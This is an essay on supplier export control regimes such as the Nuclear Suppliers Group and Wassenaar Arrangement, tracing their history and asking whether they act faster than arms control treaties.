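# Supplier export control regimes as faster stopgaps than treaties

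## Export licences, supplier groups and treaties

A supplier export control regime is an informal group of states that make the inputs of some weapon and agree on common rules for selling them abroad. The members draw up a shared list of items, promise to require a government permit to export them, and carry out that promise through national law. Four such groups exist today, none of them based on a treaty. The Nuclear Suppliers Group deals with nuclear goods, the Australia Group with chemical and biological ones, the Missile Technology Control Regime with rockets and drones, and the Wassenaar Arrangement with conventional arms and advanced industrial technology.

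A common defence of these groups is that they can act faster than treaties. A treaty can take many years to negotiate and more to enter into force, while a handful of exporters can agree to stop selling something in the meantime. This defence combines several claims, which are hard to separate without knowing what happens when a firm tries to sell a sensitive item abroad.

### From order to licence

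Suppose a firm in a European Union country makes glass-lined reaction vessels, which chemical plants use to process corrosive mixtures. A trading company abroad orders one for a factory that it says will make pesticides. The vessel is a dual-use item, a good, software or technology with both civilian and weapons uses. A lining that withstands pesticide ingredients may also withstand precursors, the chemicals used to make chemical weapon agents. The United States Government's *Australia Group Common Control List Handbook*, an illustrated guide to listed equipment, includes vessels of this kind, along with lined pumps, heat exchangers and valves.

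The firm starts with classification, comparing the vessel with the control list, an agreed list of items that need an export licence, with technical thresholds. In the EU this is Annex I to the dual-use regulation. It has ten categories, from nuclear materials to aerospace, and Mondaq's *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2026) gives 6A001, for certain acoustic systems, as an example of the numbered entries inside them. Whether an entry covers a reactor depends on the reactor's volume and the material that touches the chemicals, so one vessel can need a licence when another that looks like it in a catalogue does not. The list changes about once a year, and the firm then has to check its products again.

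A vessel that is not on the list may still need a licence. Most regimes expect their members to have a catch-all control, which requires a licence for an unlisted item if the exporter knows, suspects or is told that it is meant for a weapons programme. The Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015) require a licence when the authorities inform the exporter of a possible weapons use. An exporter that already knows of such a use must notify the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence.

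Next the firm needs a statement of who will use the vessel and for what. The trading company is only a middleman, so its own word is weak evidence. The Australia Group's guidelines refer to an authenticated end-user certificate that names both the importer and the final user. Under the guidelines, the exporting government should also satisfy itself before allowing the sale that the buyer does not intend to re-export the vessel, that the buyer's government would control a re-export under the same rules, or that nobody will pass the vessel on without the exporting government's consent.

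The file then goes to the national licensing office, which decides whether to grant an export licence, the government permit required for a controlled item to leave the country. Officials there weigh what they know about the parties, including any past refusals or diversions. They also consider whether the stated use makes sense for this equipment, what chemical activities the receiving state has and what their purpose is, and how good export controls are in that state and any country the equipment passes through. Under the guidelines, they refuse the licence if they judge that the vessel is meant for a weapons programme or that "a significant risk of diversion exists". The guidelines leave a great deal to each government's own judgement. Refusal is supposed to be the exception, and the Australia Group's *Activities* page describes it as a response to well-founded concern about diversion.

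The guidelines also cover buyers who try to avoid the question by ordering something larger. A controlled part inside an uncontrolled machine is still controlled if it is the machine's principal element and the buyer could feasibly remove it. Suppliers may not get around the list by selling a whole plant designed to make a listed precursor.

If the office grants the licence, the firm declares the shipment at customs, where officers can check the goods and the consignee against the licence. This is the exporting state's last chance to stop the shipment. An intangible transfer, the export of knowledge, software or data electronically or through people, involves no shipment to inspect, so the state relies heavily on the exporter to apply for a licence. The Arms Control Association's *The Australia Group at a Glance* dates that group's controls on transfers by e-mail, telephone and fax to June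 2002. It gives the example of a company that might need permission to fax abroad a "cookbook" for growth media, the nutrients in which microbes multiply.

### What a supplier group adds

If the office refuses, the trading company can write to a vessel maker in another country the same afternoon. If that country grants a licence, the first vessel maker has lost a sale and the refusal has not stopped the purchase. Casey (2023), in *Export Controls—International Coordination*, a report for the US Congress, writes that coordination should both keep controlled goods from being widely available elsewhere and keep a country's own exporters from losing out to foreign rivals.

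A common list partly solves the problem, since the second country's officials must at least review the order. The Nuclear Suppliers Group keeps two lists. Its trigger list covers items especially designed or prepared for nuclear use, and exporting them triggers a requirement for international safeguards in the receiving state. For states without nuclear weapons, the group asks for full-scope safeguards, which means international inspection of all nuclear material in the state, not only what it imported. The second list covers dual-use items. Before adding an item, members ask whether proliferators have sought it, whether governments can control it, and whether controlling it would be useful.

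Officials then use common guidelines to decide how strict to be. The Missile Technology Control Regime's guidelines differ most sharply in strictness from item to item. Officials judge most dual-use parts case by case. They start from a strong presumption of refusal for complete rockets and drones able to carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres, whatever the stated purpose. The guidelines prohibit the export of factories that make such systems.

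Members also notify one another when they refuse a licence, which makes the practice known as "no undercut" possible. In the Australia Group's version, a member that receives an order "essentially identical" to one a partner has refused may grant a licence only after consulting that partner. An order is essentially identical if it is for the same chemical or agent, or for equipment of the same or similar specifications and performance, and is going to the same consignee.

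The rule is narrower than its name suggests, because the second government only has to consult and may still sell afterwards. It also leaves out refusals under catch-all controls. If our vessel fell just below the threshold and the first office stopped it on suspicion, the rule would not require the neighbouring country to consult before selling its own, although the group encourages members to share news of such refusals. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* page describes an even looser system, in which members report refusals of certain dual-use exports to non-member destinations, normally every six months, and each state is solely responsible for its own decisions to sell.

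All four groups work by consensus, so every member must agree before the list or the membership changes. An agreed change binds exporters only once governments write it into law. The European Commission, for example, adopted the EU's latest list update on 14 September 2026, largely to carry over regime decisions from 2025. The European Parliament and the Council then had two months to object. According to the National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026), the new list took effect on 20 November 2026, so the EU-wide licence requirement began the year after the regimes had agreed.

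The same update also contains plurilateral controls, which are matching controls that some states adopt without a regime's formal decision. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a yearbook chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), attributes the spread of such measures to a Russian veto in the Wassenaar Arrangement.

### How a treaty differs

A state typically becomes party to a treaty by signing it and later ratifying it under its own constitutional procedure, though a latecomer may accede instead. Once enough states have ratified or acceded, the treaty enters into force and its parties owe one another a legal duty. Some treaties also provide for verification. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons accept inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency.

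The rules of supplier regimes are politically binding, meaning that governments have promised to follow them but nobody can enforce the promise as international law. The Missile Technology Control Regime has no compliance or verification provisions of its own, and partners who doubt one another's conduct raise it bilaterally. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has no formal secretariat or general budget (Japan's mission in Vienna handles the documents), and it avoids the word "member" because no treaty created it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Nuclear Suppliers Group* concludes that the group has no formal mechanism to enforce compliance.

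A treaty that bans a weapon binds the states that might want it only if they join. Because a supplier regime binds the sellers instead, it can hinder even a government that would never sign a ban. That government, however, has promised nothing beyond any assurances it gave for a particular purchase.

In practice, the distinction between treaties and supplier groups is less clear. The Biological Weapons Convention is a treaty but has no inspectorate. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 regulates exports, much as a supplier regime does, and legally requires its parties to report, but SIPRI finds that important suppliers and buyers remain outside it and that many reports are missing. The informal groups also draw on binding law. The Nuclear Suppliers Group grew out of talks on how to apply an article of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) requires all states to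 maintain export controls on weapons-related materials, and Reitmann (2025), in *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, notes that many countries outside the group follow its guidelines partly to meet that obligation.

### The four groups and their predecessor

| Group | Subject | Founded | Members | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Nuclear material and equipment, related dual-use items | 1975 | 48 | Yes | Yes |
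| Australia Group | Chemical and biological weapons inputs | 1985 | 42 states and the EU | No | No |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | Rockets, drones, their parts and technology | 1987 | 35 | Yes | No |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Conventional arms, dual-use goods and technology | 1996 | 42 | Yes | No |

The table dates the nuclear and chemical groups from their first meetings and Wassenaar from the year it became operational. A country marked "no" may still have made a partial commitment. China agreed in 1992 to adhere to the missile regime without joining it (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *Missile Technology Control Regime MTCR Factsheet*, 2017), and both Russia and China have national controls on some of the Australia Group's items.

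Wassenaar's predecessor was the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), through which the United States and 16 allies restricted sales of militarily useful technology to communist countries during the Cold War. Its members dissolved it on 31 March 1994. Like Wassenaar, CoCom had no treaty, but its members were allies with a known adversary, whereas Wassenaar is officially directed against no state and Russia was among its founders. Wassenaar governments have discretion over their own licences, but the control lists change by consensus, so one member can still block an addition. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Wassenaar Arrangement* profile therefore seems only half right that Wassenaar dropped the veto each CoCom member had over changes to the lists.

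### The claim in five premises

The Office of Technology Assessment, then the technical advisory office of the US Congress, made a careful case for supplier controls in *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994). In the report's introductory letter, the office's director conceded that controls cannot completely block a weapons programme, but said they raise its cost and difficulty and so "buy valuable time for broader nonproliferation efforts to take effect". If the broader effort is a treaty, this argument needs five premises.

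1. States can agree on a supplier group sooner than on a treaty. Much depends on where the clock stops. A group's first meeting, its first common list and the day when licence duties bind exporters in every member state may lie years apart, and the last of these is the fairest match for a treaty's entry into force.

2. The members hold inputs that a buyer cannot soon get elsewhere. A buyer has two ways out. One is a second-tier supplier, a state or network outside the main groups that sells weapons technology, often after having imported it. The other is indigenization, the replacement of denied imports with home production. The premise does not require that both stay shut for ever, only that they take long enough to matter.

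3. The members enforce the rules. With no inspectors at the level of the group, this comes down to national licensing offices, customs services and prosecutors. A buyer who needs one vessel needs only one careless country.

4. Somebody puts the delay to use. Export officials can slow a programme, but they do not negotiate treaties. A group could satisfy the first three premises and win several years in which no diplomat does anything with them.

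5. The group does not spoil the chance of a treaty. It might do so by making suppliers comfortable enough to stop negotiating. It might also antagonise the states it leaves out, whose signatures a treaty would need. Countries of the Non-Aligned Movement, for instance, have argued that the Australia Group is at odds with the Biological Weapons Convention's promise of the fullest possible technical exchange; its members reply that the group serves the convention's purpose.

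## The Nuclear Suppliers Group, from first rules to a working regime

Seven exporting states finished the Nuclear Suppliers Group's first guidelines just over six months after their first meeting, but the group did not agree until 1992 to control the ordinary industrial goods that weapons programmes were buying. Two archival accounts differ on how effective the early group was. Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, argues, largely from British files, that the group was an incomplete regime in the 1970s and began to function properly only in the 1990s. William Burr gives a more favourable account in the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014), a collection of US documents with commentary.

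### India's test and the gap in the treaty

On 18 May 1974 India set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied, which used heavy water from the United States. Canada had agreed to the sale before the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) existed, and the deal included no inspections. A month after the explosion, Henry Kissinger, the US Secretary of State, admitted to his Canadian counterpart that American safeguards had been "lousy" too.

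The Non-Proliferation Treaty had by then been in force for four years, so the supplier group was meant to repair an existing treaty rather than fill in for one not yet written. The treaty forbids its parties to supply states without nuclear weapons with equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making nuclear material unless safeguards apply, but it does not define that phrase. In 1971 some of the parties set up the Zangger Committee, named after its Swiss chairman, to work out what the phrase covered.

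The committee produced the first trigger list in 1974, along with three conditions for exports to states outside the treaty. The buyer had to promise not to use the goods for an explosion, accept IAEA safeguards on them, and attach the same conditions to any re-export. Strulak (1993), in *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, calls this the first major agreement on rules for nuclear exports. (He was a Polish ambassador who attended the group's meetings in both the 1970s and the 1990s.)

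France had refused to sign the treaty, so it did not sit on the committee. US officials worried that other suppliers would ignore the committee's list if France could undercut them by selling the same items without safeguards. The list also left out technology, covering only materials and equipment. Charles Van Doren, a senior US arms control official, told the British that it might have been wiser not to tie the committee's conclusions to the treaty, because doing so made them unacceptable to France. The United States therefore looked for a forum outside the treaty.

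### The price of French attendance

Kissinger was a slightly reluctant founder. At a staff meeting on 2 August 1974, he said he did not want the United States to "go charging around the world, like Don Quixote" when other countries had at least as much at stake. He still approved the project, beginning with approaches to Moscow and Paris. In a memorandum of 26 August, his advisers offered him a choice between a large public conference and a discreet meeting of the most advanced nuclear industrial states. He chose the discreet meeting. Burr thinks this was probably because a small group would be easier to manage and more likely to agree.

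French officials told the Americans they feared joining a "cartel" of nuclear haves. They also feared that the others would isolate them at a conference and press them into policies they could not accept. Washington could not go ahead without France, because West Germany would attend only if all the key suppliers did, and Japan was unlikely to come without the French. President Ford raised the matter with President Giscard d'Estaing in December 1974. According to *Memorandum of Conversation* (2023), an online archive's description of the US record, Giscard said France would stay outside the treaty but follow its rules. Participants stressed the need for uniform rules without a central licensing body.

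Kissinger gave the French their assurances in a letter of April 1975, which the State Department (1975) telegraphed to its embassy in Paris. The suppliers would decide "by common agreement", their meetings would be confidential and informal, and the United States did not envisage a formal institution to enforce the results. Decisions would generally not affect contracts already signed, although Kissinger left room for special cases. The consensus rule that still governs the group therefore began as a concession to get France to attend. French officials had predicted that the outcome would be the "least common denominator", and the American negotiator, George Vest, replied that this was the nature of such activities.

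The first meeting took place in London on 23 April 1975, according to *Memorandum From David Elliott and Jan Lodal of the National Security Council*, which was addressed to Kissinger. The United States, Britain, Canada, West Germany, France, the Soviet Union and Japan took part. Burr gives the date as 25 April, but Kissinger's letter also has the 23rd. *Pages 13-18 from FCO 66754* (2023), a description of the British record, covers another meeting on 18 and 19 June, and in a later memorandum Elliott and Lodal called the session planned for 16 and 17 September the "third multilateral meeting". Many fact sheets, and a 2015 article in the Indian newspaper The Hans India, wrongly date the first meeting to November 1975, probably because the participants completed their guidelines then.

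By the end of the April meeting, the seven already agreed on most of what they would later adopt. The guidelines paper is dated 5 November 1975. France accepted it around 28 November, and a working group settled the trigger list in the first two days of December. The suppliers would ask each buyer without nuclear weapons for a promise of no explosive use, safeguards on trigger-list items, physical protection of the material and control over re-exports. They would also show "restraint" in selling plants for the two routes to bomb material, enrichment (which concentrates the fissile isotope of uranium) and reprocessing (which extracts plutonium from spent reactor fuel). A buyer of an enrichment plant would need the supplier's consent to enrich uranium above 20 per cent.

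The new guidelines improved on the Zangger Committee's rules by covering technology as well as equipment and by binding France, at least politically. Vest (1976), in *George Vest to the Secretary, 'Nuclear Suppliers Status Report'*, wrote that the guidelines closed many loopholes in earlier cooperation agreements but could not prevent a country from developing nuclear weapons on its own.

### What the guidelines left out

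The hardest argument was over full-scope safeguards. Suppose a state imports one reactor and builds another by itself. If safeguards apply only to what a supplier has sold, inspectors can track the imported reactor's fuel but have no right to enter the other reactor. Full-scope safeguards would give them access to both. Canada pressed for full-scope safeguards at the September 1975 meeting. France, which had not accepted the NPT itself, saw this as "tantamount to imposing NPT obligations" on other countries that had not accepted the treaty (Vest, 1975, *Memorandum from George S. Vest to Secretary of State*).

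Before that meeting, British officials counted four of the seven suppliers in favour and believed that two more would agree if France did. The British had also explored a workaround called "contamination", under which any plant that handled safeguarded material would itself come under safeguards. The French replied that a traditional reading of the principle, which applied safeguards to whatever material the exported plants produced, would achieve practically the same result as the Canadian proposal. That reading would not have covered a domestically built reactor running on domestically produced fuel. In November the British proposed a compromise that nobody accepted, and France agreed only to reconsider the question later.

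Elliott and Lodal had advised Kissinger against forcing the issue. They thought the Americans could probably isolate France and West Germany, but had little leverage over either and had promised the French not to isolate them. They also thought a tougher line might end the talks. They recognized that the compromise would allow West Germany's nuclear deal with Brazil and French sales of reprocessing technology to South Korea and Pakistan.

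In January 1976 Elliott and Marcum (1976) passed on a report that France had decided to export no more reprocessing technology, apparently including the plant for South Korea. But that March the French foreign minister defended the sale to Pakistan as consistent with the principles agreed in London, according to a summary accompanying the State Department's *Telegram 59655 From the Department of State to the Embassy in France* (1976). His position was arguable under the text of the guidelines, which called for restraint but did not prohibit such sales. France later canceled the contract, partly because of direct American pressure.

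The guidelines also left out dual-use goods, which diplomats then called the "grey area". One British official said that treating every such export as sensitive would penalise British industry, while accepting every reasonable-sounding end use would let some goods go to weapons programmes. Delegates raised the subject between 1975 and 1977 but never seriously discussed a list of such goods.

The group also had no formal structure of its own. Britain suggested as early as June 1975 that the group would need some working mechanism for future meetings, perhaps in Vienna, where the IAEA could take part. France had made clear from the start that it would not agree to new institutions.

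### Thirteen years without a meeting

The group grew from seven to fifteen members in 1976 and 1977. In April 1977 Britain and the Soviet Union proposed a joint draft on full-scope safeguards, which cover a buyer's whole fuel cycle. According to *Pages 11-12 from FCO 66912* (2023), most delegations supported the draft but the French did not. Burr's documents show that West Germany also still opposed such safeguards that year.

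President Carter, who took office in January 1977, cared most about stopping the spread of reprocessing. His administration took that question to a new international study, the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, and there was opposition to holding another suppliers' meeting before the study finished. Joseph Nye, the official in charge of non-proliferation policy, later told Stewart that the study had kicked the dispute over full-scope safeguards "into the long grass".

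By mid-September 1977 France was arguing that the group had "fully achieved" its objectives (State Department telegram, 1977) and was talking of withdrawing or opposing further meetings. Nye warned the British that publishing the guidelines and enlarging the group would make this argument easier. On 20 and 21 September the members nevertheless agreed to publish, partly to answer complaints in developing countries about a secret cartel. The IAEA issued the guidelines in February 1978. A working group on overlapping obligations met once more that summer, but the full group did not meet again until March 1991.

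Strulak blames the long gap on commercial interest. He argues that attempts in the mid-1980s to reopen full-scope safeguards failed because some suppliers did not want to go beyond the 1977 conditions. Stewart puts more weight on French policy towards the treaty and on Carter's change of priorities. The documents support Stewart's account of 1977, since the recorded French objections mainly concern independence from the treaty and the reaction of developing countries. Strulak's explanation fits the 1980s better. Canada began requiring full-scope safeguards from its customers in 1976 and the United States did so in 1978, but Japan followed only in 1989 and Germany in 1990. Suppliers without this requirement could still sell to buyers that stricter suppliers refused. Both writers reject the Cold War as the main cause, and the joint British and Soviet draft supports them.

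Governments went on applying the published rules through national law, and twelve more states subscribed to them before 1991, but nobody updated the group's list. The Zangger Committee, an older body, kept working during those years and added detailed entries for enrichment and reprocessing equipment. By 1990 its list was considerably more detailed than the group's.

### Pakistan's inverters

An inverter controls a motor's speed by changing the frequency of its electric current. Factories and lifts use inverters, and so do gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed and need an unusually high frequency. In the late 1970s, Pakistan was building a centrifuge plant using designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from a European enrichment company, and it bought much of the equipment as separate industrial goods.

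The British learnt in 1976 that Pakistan wanted to buy inverters from Emerson Electrical Industrial Controls, a firm in Britain, for an ordnance factory in Rawalpindi, according to a note from the British embassy in Washington that Locke (1978) forwarded to Nye in *UK Inquiry on Exports of Inverters to Pakistan*. Officials had reason to suspect that the real destination was a centrifuge plant, but they did nothing to stop the export because they could find no way to prevent it under British law.

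By March 1978 Emerson had a second enquiry from Pakistan. The specification had changed slightly, and technical experts in London were now more inclined to think the inverters were for a centrifuge plant. The British asked whether Washington thought the trigger list covered inverters. Locke replied that they might fall within "the spirit if not the letter" of it. He added that the United States had no information about any Pakistani work on centrifuge enrichment.

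In July, Frank Allaun, a member of parliament, asked whether the trade secretary, Edmund Dell, had approved the sale. Dell answered that he had not, but that Emerson needed no licence because the goods were not on the British control order. Hansard's *HC Deb 26 July 1978 vol 954 c787W* (1978) records the parliamentary exchange. The contract was for twelve large inverters at £1.25 million, according to *Page 130 from FCO 372113* (2023), and Emerson refused to give it up.

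Inside the government, the case against a control was serious. *Page 159 from FCO 372113* (2023) describes a letter pointing out that inverters had many civil uses, that several countries made them, and that a refusal might only delay Pakistan. Pakistan also had similar inverters from an earlier contract and engineers trained to repair them. *Pages 125-129 from FCO 372113* (2023) reports an assessment that Pakistan knew enough about the design to have an ordinary electronics manufacturer make more. In October Dell wrote that his misgivings were as strong as ever, but he accepted that a control was the only practicable way to stop this sale and thought it essential to persuade other suppliers to impose controls too.

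Britain imposed export controls on inverters on 9 November 1978, about two years after first hearing of Pakistan's interest in them. The controls covered inverters with a multi-phase output of 600 to 2,000 hertz. Mains electricity runs at 50 or 60 hertz, so they did not affect most ordinary equipment. In Hansard's *HC Deb 11 July 1979 vol 970 c200W* (1979), Allaun stated that a third of the inverters ordered had reached Pakistan before the government stopped the rest, which were finished but still in the factory.

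Britain then told other suppliers about the gap in the trigger list and asked them to take parallel steps, according to the State Department cable *UK Approach to Supplier Governments on Pakistan* (1 November 1978). It approached five countries that it believed made suitable inverters and six more that it thought could make them. It did not approach a longer list of possible makers, including the Soviet Union, China, India, Israel and Brazil.

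The United States sent its own appeal to twelve governments on 4 November, dealing mainly with reprocessing but also mentioning the inverters. The National Security Archive (2011) has published the replies, which were mostly sympathetic. The Netherlands, from which Khan had taken his designs, cooperated fully. A Spanish official was just as willing to cooperate when the British ambassador called on him, apparently about Britain's separate appeal on inverters. Sweden thought it would be difficult to control goods that were not on the trigger list. A West German diplomat doubted that Pakistan wanted a bomb and was confident that his country's controls were "more than adequate", although Pakistani buyers had already made significant purchases there.

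By August 1981 the United States had made about 300 such appeals. Richard Williamson, a US arms control official, judged the campaign "relatively successful", especially against enrichment. He cited centrifuge rotors, which Switzerland had blocked, and centrifuge bellows from France, where the supply stopped after 1,000 had got through. Washington had needed several appeals to persuade West Germany to halt inverter exports. Williamson's agency had helped run the campaign, which is a reason for caution about his verdict. The CIA had warned in December 1978 that, despite these efforts, Pakistan might obtain the main components it still lacked.

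### How much the early group achieved

Stewart believes that if the group had kept meeting, it would probably have become a key forum for controlling the goods that Pakistan and Iraq sought. There is some direct support for this in Locke's observation that the inverters seemed to fit a "Gray Area" item that Washington was proposing for the group's agenda. The group never met to discuss the item, and each government then had to hear the case separately, decide whether it believed the intelligence, and find a basis in its own law.

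But the group was still meeting in 1976, with Britain in the chair, when the British first learnt of the order, and it adopted no dual-use control then. In 1978 the British were also wary of using the group because the Soviet Union was a member and might exploit the affair to improve its relations with Pakistan. France preferred informal approaches. West Germany would have had to agree to any common rule, and its officials saw no problem with their existing controls. Regular meetings might have saved some months and produced a common description of the item, but they seem unlikely to have produced an agreed list in time to affect Pakistan's first purchases.

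Even in 1981, Britain took its proposal for multilateral controls on centrifuge components to the Zangger Committee rather than the Nuclear Suppliers Group. It explained that the committee had more members and drew its authority from treaty commitments, which made it less open to the charge of discrimination. But the committee could interpret only the treaty's phrase about specially designed equipment, so the controls it adopted did little to restrict goods with ordinary industrial uses.

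Burr does not deny any of the gaps. He describes a group that agreed only to what its least willing member would accept and stopped meeting over its differences, but he gives it more credit for bringing France in and for guidelines that served as a reference for national policy. The diplomacy of 1978 partly supports him. The British and Americans appealed mainly to fellow members and could argue that a ban on inverters matched the group's purpose even though the list did not mention them. The two accounts differ mostly over what counts as having a regime. Stewart's standard is more useful for judging the claim that supplier groups are quick, because a licensing officer cannot refuse an item based only on a shared purpose, the position British officials were in in 1976.

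### The Hague and Warsaw

The group met again in The Hague from 5 to 7 March 1991, days after the end of the Gulf War. By then, members knew that many of them had sold Iraq equipment and materials for its nuclear weapons programme, including goods that were not specifically nuclear. Burr and Stewart treat the exposure of that programme as the main reason for the revival, but it was not the only one. Strulak recalls a shared view forming towards the end of 1990 that dual-use controls needed tightening. Carlton Thorne, who chaired the working group that drew up those controls, denied that Iraq had suddenly revealed the problem, but credited the war with winning the support needed for early agreement.

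*Pages 10-12 from FCO 177-95* (2023), which describes the British summary of the meeting, notes some initial concern that the meeting was so informal. All 26 states that followed the guidelines attended, and they set up the working group on dual-use goods. The group met four times and reached consensus by February 1992. At a meeting in Warsaw that ended on 3 April, 27 members adopted a list of some 65 dual-use items with its own guidelines. Under these, suppliers should not transfer an item if the buyer would use it for nuclear explosives or in a fuel cycle outside safeguards, or if the risk of diversion was unacceptable. The arrangement took effect on 1 January 1993. Members also agreed to meet at least once a year, exchange information and notify one another of refusals.

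At the Warsaw meeting, members also agreed to require full-scope safeguards for all significant new nuclear exports to states without nuclear weapons, with exceptions for safety and existing contracts. Most members already had some such rule, though British officials noted that the terms varied and that implementation had been patchy. France had indicated by March 1991 that it was ready to accept the condition, and it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in August 1992. Its objection to imposing the treaty's obligations through export policy no longer made sense once it was prepared to accept the treaty itself. On this rule, the treaty helped to complete the supplier regime, which is the reverse of what one would expect from a stopgap.

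The members still could not agree on anything stronger than "restraint" for enrichment and reprocessing technology, and they kept discussing the subject for most of the next two decades. By 1994 there were concerns about whether Russia's plans to supply India with a power reactor and enriched uranium met the new safeguards condition. The group formally made an exception for India in 2008.

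## How much faster supplier groups form than treaties

The Nuclear Suppliers Group had its guidelines 18 months after India's test, but members took almost 18 years to agree on full-scope safeguards and a list of dual-use goods. Either figure could describe the group's speed, so it helps to separate four dates and count the time to each from the event that prompted suppliers to act.

The first national control is the day a supplier first requires a licence for the goods. The first joint meeting is when the main suppliers first meet, and the common list is what they agree to control. The system is working once members' licensing offices apply the list and members have a routine for meeting and exchanging information. For a treaty, the nearest equivalent of agreeing the common list is the day the agreed text opens for signature, and the nearest equivalent of a working system is the day the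 treaty enters into force.

The table gives rounded intervals in months. The treaties are the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons and provides for inspections.

| Case | Start of the count | First national control | First joint meeting | Common list, or treaty open for signature | Working system, or treaty in force |
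|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | India's test, May 1974 | already in place | 11 | 18 | 223 |
| Australia Group | UN finding on chemical weapons, March 1984 | 1 | 15 | over 15 | over 15 |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | US directive, November 1982 | 0 | 7 | 28 | 69 |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | End of CoCom, March 1994 | already in place | already meeting | 21 | 31 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | First US draft, August 1965 | – | – | 34 | 55 |
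| Biological Weapons Convention | British draft, July 1969 | – | – | 33 | 69 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Geneva working group, March 1980 | – | – | 154 | 205 |

Some of these entries involve a judgement. The nuclear group's 18 months end with the meeting of 1 and 2 December 1975, where a working group agreed on the trigger list, according to *Page 30 from FCO 66759* (2023). Its 223 months end in January 1993, when the dual-use controls took effect and members had agreed to meet every year and report refusals. Someone who thinks the trigger list was enough to count as a system would end the second count in the 1970s.

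The Australia Group's entries are open-ended because its first meeting, in June 1985, only began harmonising national measures. The missile regime's 28 months are counted to the consensus of March 1985, but the seven governments did not publish their guidelines until April 1987, 53 months from the same starting point. They held their first policy meeting in September 1988 and agreed to meet regularly.

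### What the table shows

Governments acting alone were by far the fastest. According to the Australia Group's *Background Paper*, several began requiring licenses to export chemical weapons precursors in April 1984, the month after a UN mission found that chemical weapons had been used in the Iran-Iraq War. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature 106 months after that finding and entered into force after 157. This is the best case for supplier controls as a stopgap, since both responses concerned the same weapon and can be timed from the same event.

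The supplier groups' speed advantage over treaties is much less consistent when measured by the time each took to produce a working system. Wassenaar took 31 months, less than any of the treaties. But the missile regime took as long as the Biological Weapons Convention, and the nuclear group took longer than the Chemical Weapons Convention, largely because the group's members stopped meeting between the late 1970s and 1991.

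The missile talks even lasted longer than the negotiation of the biological convention. The United States and six allies took 46 months from their first joint meeting to an announcement, while the biological convention went from a British draft to signature in 33 months. This comparison somewhat understates the missile regime's speed, because the seven governments reached consensus after only 21 months and agreed to apply the restrictions before they officially took effect. Ozga (1994), in *A Chronology of the Missile Technology Control Regime*, reports that France then delayed the announcement by demanding American concessions over the Treaty of Rarotonga, which created a nuclear-free zone in the South Pacific, where France was testing nuclear weapons. Other suppliers could not adopt the guidelines during the delay because they had not been published.

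The results also depend on where the count starts. The White House's *Nuclear Capable Missile Technology Transfer Policy* (1982) ordered strict national controls and told officials to seek other suppliers' cooperation, so it is a reasonable starting point for the missile regime. But the United States had already restricted exports of space-launch technology in 1972, and India's launch of a space rocket in July 1980 was among the events that alarmed US officials. If the count starts with that launch, the regime took 81 months to be announced.

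For the nuclear group, a later start has the opposite effect. From the meeting in The Hague in March 1991, members needed 22 months to draw up a dual-use list and bring it into force. A British minister told parliament that the 27 participating states intended to apply the new controls by the end of 1992 (Hansard, *HC Deb 15 July 1992 vol 211 c735W*, 1992), and they missed that target by at most a day. The group could move quickly once its members wanted the same thing, but for most of the preceding 17 years they had not.

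The treaty counts are probably a little low, because they start with a draft or a formal negotiation rather than when the danger arose. The UN General Assembly called for an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons in December 1961, 44 months before the first American draft.

Four cases are too few to give a typical time, and a table of existing groups leaves out failed attempts. In 1991 and 1992, the United States tried to get the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to restrain their arms sales to the Middle East. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls* (2006), the effort failed because the five could not agree on which weapons they could sell and to whom. The table also leaves out failed treaty talks. Negotiations on an inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention, for example, collapsed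 in 2001.

The four cases are also not independent. The United States pressed for three of them, many of the same governments belong to all four, and the later groups borrowed methods from the earlier ones. No comparable treaty on missiles was under negotiation in the 1980s, so nobody knows how long one would have taken. The table is enough to reject the claim that a supplier group is always faster than a treaty, but not to estimate how many months a group would save in controlling a new weapon.

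### How Wassenaar replaced CoCom

Wassenaar's founders missed their own deadline by more than two years, even though the group should have been easy to set up. They had been drawing up joint lists since 1949 in CoCom and already had the licensing laws they needed.

In mid-1993 the United States proposed to its allies replacing CoCom with a broader arrangement. On 16 November CoCom's 17 members agreed to close it and negotiate a "New Forum". Accounts differ on who first wanted to end CoCom. *The Reincarnation of CoCom* (Lipson 1999) cites American officials who traced the decision to a summit between Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin that April, and a journalist who attributed it to German pressure. Members' reasons for wanting a successor are less disputed. The Gulf War had shown how much Iraq had been able to buy, and in *The Wassenaar Arrangement* (1996) Lynn Davis, the US under secretary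 of state responsible for arms control, acknowledged that American firms and allies had been among the sellers.

*Pages 36-37 from FCO 177-1303* (2023) describes a Norwegian invitation to a meeting on guidelines at CoCom's Paris offices on 6 December 1993, less than three weeks after the decision. Negotiators hoped to have the new arrangement ready when CoCom closed on 31 March 1994. When they missed that date, the members agreed to keep using CoCom's lists, with each government deciding for itself what to license. Members could no longer veto one another's sales during this interval, which some people called "NoCom".

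The main obstacle was Russia. It had said in January 1994 that it wanted to join, but the United States objected to its arms sales to Iran, which included submarines, tanks and combat aircraft. That October the Dutch chairman of the talks, Frans Engering, still expected to finish by the end of the year. At a meeting in December, the Americans reportedly pressed to start without Russia. The Europeans refused because they believed a group without Russia would be neither effective nor legitimate.

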